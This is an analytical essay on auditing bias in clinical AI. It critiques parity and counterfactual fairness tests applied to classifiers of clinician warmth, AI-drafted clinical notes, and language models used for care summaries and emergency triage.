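| Patient engagement | −10.7 (−24.7 to 5.5) | White patients |
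| Patient nervousness | −0.2 (−9.7 to 6.2) | White patients |

Chen and colleagues read the greater warmth, engagement and attentiveness toward White patients as consistent with implicit bias among clinicians. The other differences fit this account less well. Earlier studies had found clinicians more dominant with Black patients. To explain the opposite result here, the researchers suggest that clinicians were responding to White patients' nervousness. They also suggest that lower interactivity with White patients could mean that clinicians paused to listen. Both explanations are possible, but explanations this flexible could make almost any set of differences count as favouring White patients.

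The evidence for some of the differences is also weak. With 17 tests, about one would be significant by chance, and only dominance (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction. For patient nervousness, the paper gives a p-value of 0.047 but a z-score of 0.49, which would normally mean a p-value of 0.62. Both can be right if the z-score was calculated without adjusting for ties, but then nearly all the visits had the same score and the result depends on perhaps 15 of the 691.

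### The same gap with two explanations

Like a flagged rate, the rate at which a classifier predicts warmth depends on how warm clinicians are and how often the classifier errs. Chen and colleagues first treated a gap in predictions as a sign of a biased classifier, which makes sense only if clinicians were equally warm to both groups in the coded visits. They then treated the same kind of gap as a sign of biased clinicians. The two readings can both be right only if clinicians in the same trial treated White and non-white patients alike in 91 visits and differently in the other 691.

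The second step is also a parity test, because it compares predictions by race without using human ratings. If the researchers had tested their software for parity on the uncoded visits, it would have failed for seven signals. For warmth, the predictions favoured White patients in both steps. The researchers treated this gap as evidence that the software was unbiased when it was not significant in the small sample, but as evidence of bias among clinicians when it was significant in the large one.

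The human ratings show that parity can be badly misleading here. Bedmutha and colleagues report that, in the coded visits, the share of segments that people rated high differed between the two racial groups by 18.9 percentage points for clinician warmth, 17.8 for engagement and 0.6 for attentiveness. A perfect classifier would have reproduced these gaps and, with enough data, would have failed a parity test for bias on warmth and engagement. For attentiveness, where the ratings were almost equal, the classifier's 13-point gap must have come from its errors or from the small test sample, unless the two papers used different cutoffs between high and low.

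A bad classifier easily passes a parity test. One that labels each segment by coin toss satisfies parity, apart from random variation. A balanced accuracy of 0.581 means that the true-positive rate is only 16 points above the false-positive rate. If both rates are the same for White and non-white patients, a real gap of 19 points between the groups appears as a gap of 3 points in the classifier's output.

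The gaps in predicted attentiveness and engagement also changed direction. The classifiers predicted both more often for non-white patients in the coded segments, but more often for White patients in the uncoded visits. Chance could explain the reversal, because the intervals for the coded segments include gaps in both directions. But the coded visits also yielded more segments on average (5.6 each, compared with 3.1 for the uncoded visits), so even a sound test on the coded visits might not have applied to the uncoded ones.

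*Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient–provider communication* (Bedmutha, Bascom and colleagues, 2024) uses a better way to connect such signals to clinicians' attitudes. It compares 15 clinicians' scores on a test of implicit racial bias with human ratings of their visits. Clinicians with a stronger bias showed less warmth and less dominance. The sample is small, but the result does not depend on a classifier's errors.

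### Why the researchers chose parity

Chen and colleagues say they chose demographic parity because it is intuitive and can be applied to imbalanced data like theirs. The second reason has some merit. Testing equalized odds requires enough high-rated segments in each group. The 17 coded visits with non-white patients probably contained about 95 segments, and if 2% of these were rated high for patient irritation, there would be only about two. A true-positive rate based on two segments can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Parity uses every segment, so its result is more stable.

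But that number does not measure the classifier's errors. For irritation, the right conclusion was that the data could not show whether the classifier was fair. For warmth, the data allowed a direct check. In each group, people rated at least a third of the segments high, including 30 or more segments with non-white patients. With that many, the true-positive rate would have a standard error of 7 to 9 points, small enough to reveal a very large difference in accuracy.

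### Twenty segments are not twenty patients

The bootstrap resampled individual segments as if they were independent, although several could come from one visit. A clinician who is warm in the first three minutes will probably be warm in the next three, so a second segment from the same visit adds less information than one from another visit. The intervals are therefore too narrow.

Anglin gives a standard approximation for how much the variance grows when texts come in clusters:

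design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here B is the average number of texts per cluster, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With 5.6 segments per visit and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.4, so the interval should be about 1.5 (√2.4) times as wide. For attentiveness, it would then run from about −46 to 20 points.

How much this matters depends on how Chen and colleagues split the data for training and testing. The widths of their intervals suggest a test set of about a fifth of the coded segments, with roughly 20 from non-white patients. If they assigned segments at random, those 20 came from most of the 17 patients, but the classifiers had trained on other segments of the same visits. If they kept all segments from a visit together, the 20 came from only three or four patients.

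In Anglin's simulations, even with three texts per person and a ρ of about 0.1, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 92% of the time. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole people and keeps each person's texts together, also needs enough people. With fewer than 20 people and about 30 texts each, its intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Resampling people and then texts within each person worked better. The recorded visits are also clustered by clinician, and only 22 clinicians account for the coded segments. A few warm clinicians who saw mostly White patients could create a gap on their own.

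### What it would take to show equality

Wider intervals would have made the software look fairer by the researchers' rule, because a wider interval is more likely to contain zero. With only five patients, a classifier would almost always pass. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about or that there are too few data to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe confusing the two as one of the most widespread mistakes in science.

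The check on the transcripts has the same weakness. The word error rate was 51.1% for White patients and 44.3% for non-white patients, and Chen and colleagues called this balanced because the p-value was 0.22. A Welch t-test on the same published figures gives a p-value of about 0.06. Tomek and colleagues recommend this test as the default because it does not assume equal variance in both groups.

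An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large and asks whether the data rule this out in both directions. In practice, the 90% interval must lie entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% and not 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

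*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses this approach to audit insurance prices. The algorithm passes if the interval is entirely inside the margin and fails if it is entirely outside. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

Chen and colleagues did not state a margin. Their published intervals allow approximate 90% intervals to be calculated, here in percentage points and without any correction for clustering:

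| Signal | Approximate 90% interval | Margin of ±10 points | Margin of ±20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician warmth | −7 to 26 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| Clinician engagement | −23 to 1 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| Clinician attentiveness | −31 to 5 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| Clinician dominance | −16 to 15 | Insufficient information | Pass |
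| Patient irritation | −7 to 7 | Pass | Pass |

With a margin of 10 points, only four of the 17 classifiers would pass: those for patient irritation, patient nervousness, patient respect and clinician respect. These four also performed worst when the researchers tested the classifiers on human transcripts. They would pass because their signals are so rare that the predicted rates have little room to differ, and a 10-point margin is far too wide for something that happens in 2% of segments. The classifiers for warmth, engagement and attentiveness, which mattered most to the conclusion about clinicians, would fail even with a margin of 20 points.

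The attentiveness estimate has a standard error of about 11 points. If there were no true gap, an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin would require about ten times as many segments, from (11 × 2.93 / 10)². The 2.93 is the sum of 1.645, for the strictness of the two tests, and 1.28, for the desired chance of passing. Clustering would raise the requirement further.

The margin can also apply to a ratio. Drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25. These limits happen to be the four-fifths threshold and its reciprocal. But a drug company must show that the whole interval is inside that range, while fairness auditors usually check only whether the observed ratio is.

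Whether an audit should require proof of fairness or proof of a violation depends on its purpose. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) also set a tolerance in advance, but they assume that a gap is within it until the data show otherwise. They offer a strict test for certifying a violation, where a false accusation would do serious harm, and a more sensitive one for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse. Neither test certifies fairness when it finds no violation. Chen and colleagues needed positive evidence that their software was sound before they used it to draw conclusions about clinicians, so proof of fairness was the right requirement for their audit.

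Passing an equivalence test for parity would still have shown only that the predicted rates were similar. To support the second step, the researchers needed to test the classifiers' error rates, for example by showing that the true-positive and false-positive rates each differed by less than five points between White and non-white patients. This is worth checking because the same team later found, in *SocialLM* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2026), that large language models' performance in identifying 20 social behaviours in clinical transcripts varied with the patient's race.

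## Notes drafted by AI: comparing rates and changing only the patient's identity

Chen and colleagues used visits that researchers had recorded for a trial. Many clinics now record visits routinely with ambient AI tools, which turn the conversation into a draft note for the clinician to edit. Researchers can therefore compare the AI draft with the version the clinician approved. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for 66,297 note sections from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine. Their list of 251 terms flagged 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions.

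Each final section has its own draft as a comparison, so differences between patients or illnesses can't explain the rise. There are four possible combinations:

| Draft | Final version | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 48,016 (72.4%) |
| Flagged | Flagged | 11,836 (17.9%) |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 4,074 (6.1%) |
| Flagged | Not flagged | 2,371 (3.6%) |

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired data, uses only the last two rows. If editing added and removed flags equally often, each of those rows would have about 3,200 sections, and a gap as large as the observed one would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

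Zhou and colleagues conclude that editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language. That is true of the totals, but unflagged drafts outnumbered flagged ones by nearly four to one, so clinicians had more chances to add a flag than to remove one. They removed the flag from 16.7% of flagged drafts and added one to 7.8% of the others. At those rates, editing would lower the flagged rate in any clinic where more than about 32% of drafts were flagged. The study also left out 32,034 pairs in which the final section was empty. If some clinicians deleted a whole section because they disliked its wording, the study undercounts removals.

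Many of the flags are probably false alarms. "Control" accounts for 35% of the flagged words in the drafts and "believes" for another 17%. Clinicians routinely write about control of blood pressure or pain, and the list also caught "non-alcoholic", which usually describes a liver disease. The number of flagged words rises by 16% between draft and final version with the full list, and by 42% without "control" and "believes". If most uses of those two words are harmless, the 16% figure understates the effect of editing.

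The words that clinicians added look more like doubt language. The most common were "states" (1,176 times) and "apparently" (853 times), and a few clinicians added "unreliable" or "poor historian". A clinician would seldom call a patient a poor historian during the visit, so software that drafts notes from the conversation would rarely write the phrase. Some of the rise may come from opinions that clinicians held during the visit but didn't express until they edited the note.

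### A parity check on drafts, edits and final notes

Zhou and colleagues did not compare patients by race, sex, age or insurance. Such comparisons are rare for these tools. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of ambient AI in real clinics and found none that reported results by language and demographic group. One study outside that sample, *Ambient scribe in general practice*, found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but the summaries were worse when patients switched languages during the visit.

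With each patient's group attached, data like those from Irvine would allow three parity checks. A check on the drafts compares what the software produced from each group's visits. A check on the final notes compares what later readers will see. The third check, on the editing, is the easiest to get wrong, as two invented clinics show:

| | Flagged drafts | Flagged drafts cleared | Other drafts newly flagged | Flagged final notes |
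|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic, group A | 30% | 17% | 8% | 30.5% |
| First clinic, group B | 20% | 17% | 8% | 23.0% |
| Second clinic, group A | 20% | 10% | 8% | 24.4% |
| Second clinic, group B | 20% | 24% | 8% | 21.6% |

At the first clinic, clinicians edit both groups' notes in the same way, at roughly the rates from Irvine. The flagged rate still rises by half a percentage point for group A and three percentage points for group B, because group B has more unflagged drafts to which clinicians can add flagged language. An auditor who compared only the net change would conclude that the clinicians treated group B more harshly.

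At the second clinic, the drafts satisfy parity exactly, and the final notes pass the four-fifths threshold with a ratio of 0.89. But clinicians clear flagged drafts more than twice as often for group B. The check on editing should therefore compare the two middle columns between groups, not the net change.

A gap in the drafts is harder to interpret because a comparison of rates can't separate its possible causes. The software may word things differently for different patients, the patients may have come with different problems, and clinicians may have spoken to them differently. Ekstrom points out that speech recognition, the first step in these tools, is also less accurate for some racial and dialect groups.

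### Changing "Mrs" to "Mr"

A counterfactual test isolates one of them. The researcher gives software the same case twice, changing only the patient's race, sex or age, and compares the results. The software is counterfactually fair if, for every case and every possible output,

P(output | this case, described as group a) = P(output | this case, described as group b)

This resembles conditional parity taken to its limit, since the two patients are alike in every recorded respect except one.

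Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied the test to real records in which social workers at a London local authority had described the needs of 617 older people. Rickman made a male and a female version of each description and had four language models summarize both.

Llama 3, released by Meta in 2024, showed no significant differences between summaries about men and women. Google's Gemma, also from 2024, used about 5% more words related to physical health and 8% more related to mental health in the summaries about men. One man's summary listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary for a woman with the identical record mentioned "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were very rare, so the difference came mostly from details Gemma left out of the women's summaries.

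Some of the differences resembled the stigmatizing language in clinical notes. T5, an older Google model, wrote that a man was reluctant to have cream applied to a rash. When only the gender in the record was changed, it wrote that the woman refused care and was "verbally and physically abusive". But single pairs can mislead. Rickman also counted subjective words such as "dirty" and "rude" across all the summaries, and T5's totals for men and women did not differ significantly. Gemma's were almost identical, at 22,153 for men and 22,143 for women. Gemma would have passed a parity check on those words, even though its summaries played down women's illnesses.

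The same test can be used on a detector. Before scoring the summaries, Rickman ran three sentiment classifiers on the paired originals and discarded one because it gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender. Xue and colleagues could use the same check to see whether their BERT detector treated the word "transgender" itself as a sign of stigma.

### ClinicalBERT and the word "refused"

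A model that learns from biased notes might be expected to repeat their bias. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026), the results often pointed the other way. ClinicalBERT learned from the Boston intensive-care notes by predicting missing words. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, described the patient in each as one of eight combinations of race and gender, hid a word, and measured how probable the model considered words such as "refused" or "agitated". The score for a word is

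log P(word | sentence, described group) − log P(word | sentence, White man)

so a negative score means that the model considered the word less likely than for a White man.

Notes about Black patients contained "refused" about twice as often as those about White patients (15.4 versus 7.8 times per 10,000 words), but ClinicalBERT gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to the notes, as did 12 of 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mostly from the model rather than the notes, so rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

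The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The paper's tables list only 17 significant results, and the 32 apparently include comparisons that were not significant, such as those for "cooperative". Sixteen of the 17 can be checked against the published word rates, and 13 of those 16 contradict the rates.

However, the word rates seem to come from a very small sample. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, as it would be in a sample of 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, the sample for Black patients had about 13,000 words, and "agitated" appeared in it six times. If it had appeared five times, its rate would have been lower than for White patients instead of higher, removing the contradiction. One occurrence more or less would reverse 7 of the 13 contradictions.

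The number of tests is also a problem. Testing 17 words across seven groups gives up to 119 comparisons, and about six of them would be significant by chance. Soetan reports that all 17 results survived a correction for multiple testing, but this seems possible only if the correction covered just those 17. Correcting for all the comparisons would leave about four results, all showing that the model assigned a lower probability to "requested" or "agreed" for Black patients.

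Even a well-supported contradiction between the word rates and the model's predictions would not show that the model invented the bias, because the rates cover whole notes and the predictions concern one fixed sentence. If Black patients' notes describe more disagreements about treatment, "refused" will be more common in them without being more likely in any particular sentence. Clinicians also rarely write "the Black female patient refused", as Soetan acknowledges, so the model had few chances to learn the association the test looks for.

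### Equal rates and changed answers

Parity and the counterfactual test can give different results for the same software. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used both on five language models that assigned emergency patients one of five urgency levels. The cases came from Boston records, with invented first names, and 9,346 of them had a copy in which the patient had the opposite gender and a new name. The parity difference below compares the shares of women and men who received one of the two most urgent levels.

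| Model | Parity difference | Pairs given different levels | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.4 points | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.1 points | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.7 points | 43.8% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.4 points | 9.9% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.2 points | 12.7% | 0.92 |

All five are within the 5-point tolerance that the researchers set in advance. But Nemotron gave the man and the woman different levels in nearly half of the pairs. These differences went in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out in the rates. DeepSeek, by contrast, treated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 4%, but many of these differences didn't cross the line between the second and third levels, which was the cutoff for the parity check.

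A model's answer can change for reasons other than gender. When Young and Matthews replaced one Black woman's name with another, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, Gemini changed its answer in 18.5% of cases. This was more often than when they changed both name and gender, although they ran the two tests through different providers. Repeating the same case changed the answer only 0.4% of the time, so the model was reacting to details that should not matter. The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number. When only the gender words were changed in the cases given to DeepSeek, changes against women still outnumbered changes against men by 1.57 to 1, while changing only the name produced no clear direction.

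The same two researchers took more precautions in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which tested 17 models on pain treatment. In the larger of its two studies, they compared each patient with a White man with the same case, and none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. They recommend using several names for each group, so that a response to one name is not mistaken for a response to race, and reporting how often a model changes its answer when the input stays the same.

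### What the test leaves out

Comparing notes that differ only in the patient's identity removes innocent explanations for differences in flagged rates, such as diagnosis, department and note length. But it can miss bias that is already in the notes. Suppose clinicians write "claims" more often about Black patients, and software summarizes their notes. Changing "Black" to "White" in a note leaves "claims" in place, so both versions produce the same summary. The software passes this test, but a parity check on its summaries of real notes would show that they cast more doubt on Black patients.

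The test also can't cover patients whose circumstances don't carry over when their identity is changed. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and Young and Matthews left pregnancy out of their triage pairs. A test that swaps gender therefore largely can't examine stigmatizing language in obstetrics, which several audits of birth notes have studied.

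Real patients differ in more than a label, including in how they describe pain, whether relatives speak for them, and whether they switch languages mid-sentence. If a researcher edits only the transcript of a visit, the test will miss any speech recognition errors caused by the patient's accent. Testing an ambient AI tool properly would require actors with different accents to read the same script, and even then the test would leave out differences in what patients say.

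For drafts like those at Irvine, the two methods work best together. If the drafts show a gap but the software passes a counterfactual test, the gap is more likely to come from the visits or the speech recognition than from how the software words its notes.

### When the rates are equal and high

Neither parity nor a counterfactual test of identity limits how much stigmatizing language the notes contain. Andrews and colleagues objected that parity can hold while clinicians treat every group badly, and the experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They varied both the wording, from neutral to 21 stigmatizing phrases, and the patient's identity. The cases were of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, and each came in 128 combinations of details such as name, age, gender and race.

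The wording affected the language models' treatment choices far more than the patient's identity did. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the models toward less care, and the shift grew as the researchers added more of them. Some of the harsher versions also changed the facts, as in the oxycodone example, so wording may not explain the whole effect. Still, an audit that changed only the patients' identities would have found little wrong with these models.

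Suppose one stigmatizing note in ten leads a reader, human or software, to choose less care than the patient needs. At one hospital, 6% of the notes about group A and 3% of those about group B contain stigmatizing language. At another, 40% of the notes about each group do. The first hospital fails any reasonable parity check, and the second passes. But per 1,000 notes about each group, the language harms six patients in group A and three in group B at the first hospital, compared with 40 in each group at the second. Patients in both groups are therefore much better off at the first hospital.

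A hospital can pass a parity check by making its notes worse. If 10.0% of one group's notes and 7.8% of another's are flagged, the ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths threshold. Zhou and colleagues found that editing raised the overall rate by 2.6 percentage points. If it raised both groups' rates by that much, they would become 12.6% and 10.4%, and the ratio would be 0.83, which passes.

Equal rates may not mean equal harm either. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, stigmatizing language changed treatment choices most for fibromyalgia, perhaps because no laboratory test can confirm the patient's account. A group with more fibromyalgia patients could therefore lose more care than another group, even if both groups' notes were flagged at the same rate.

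Cleaning up the notes just before a model reads them is not a reliable remedy. Huang and colleagues had the models first rewrite the notes in neutral language, but this helped less than giving the models more time to reason, and neither approach removed the effect. Clinicians can copy stigmatizing terms from one note into the next, as Xavier and colleagues point out, so it is better to catch the wording in the draft, before anyone signs it.

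The level of flagged language is harder to compare between hospitals than the gap between patient groups, because word lists differ so much. At Irvine, removing "control" from the list would lower the level considerably, even with the same notes. But a hospital that keeps the same detector can track its own level over time if it occasionally checks that the detector's error rates haven't changed.

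Tracking only the overall rate can hide a widening gap between groups. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients belong to a group with a flagged rate of 12%, and the rate for everyone else is 10%. After a training course, the rate for everyone else falls to 5%, while the smaller group's stays at 12%. The overall rate drops from 10.2% to 5.7%, which looks like a success, but the parity ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.42. Publishing each group's rate, with the number of notes behind it, would show both changes.
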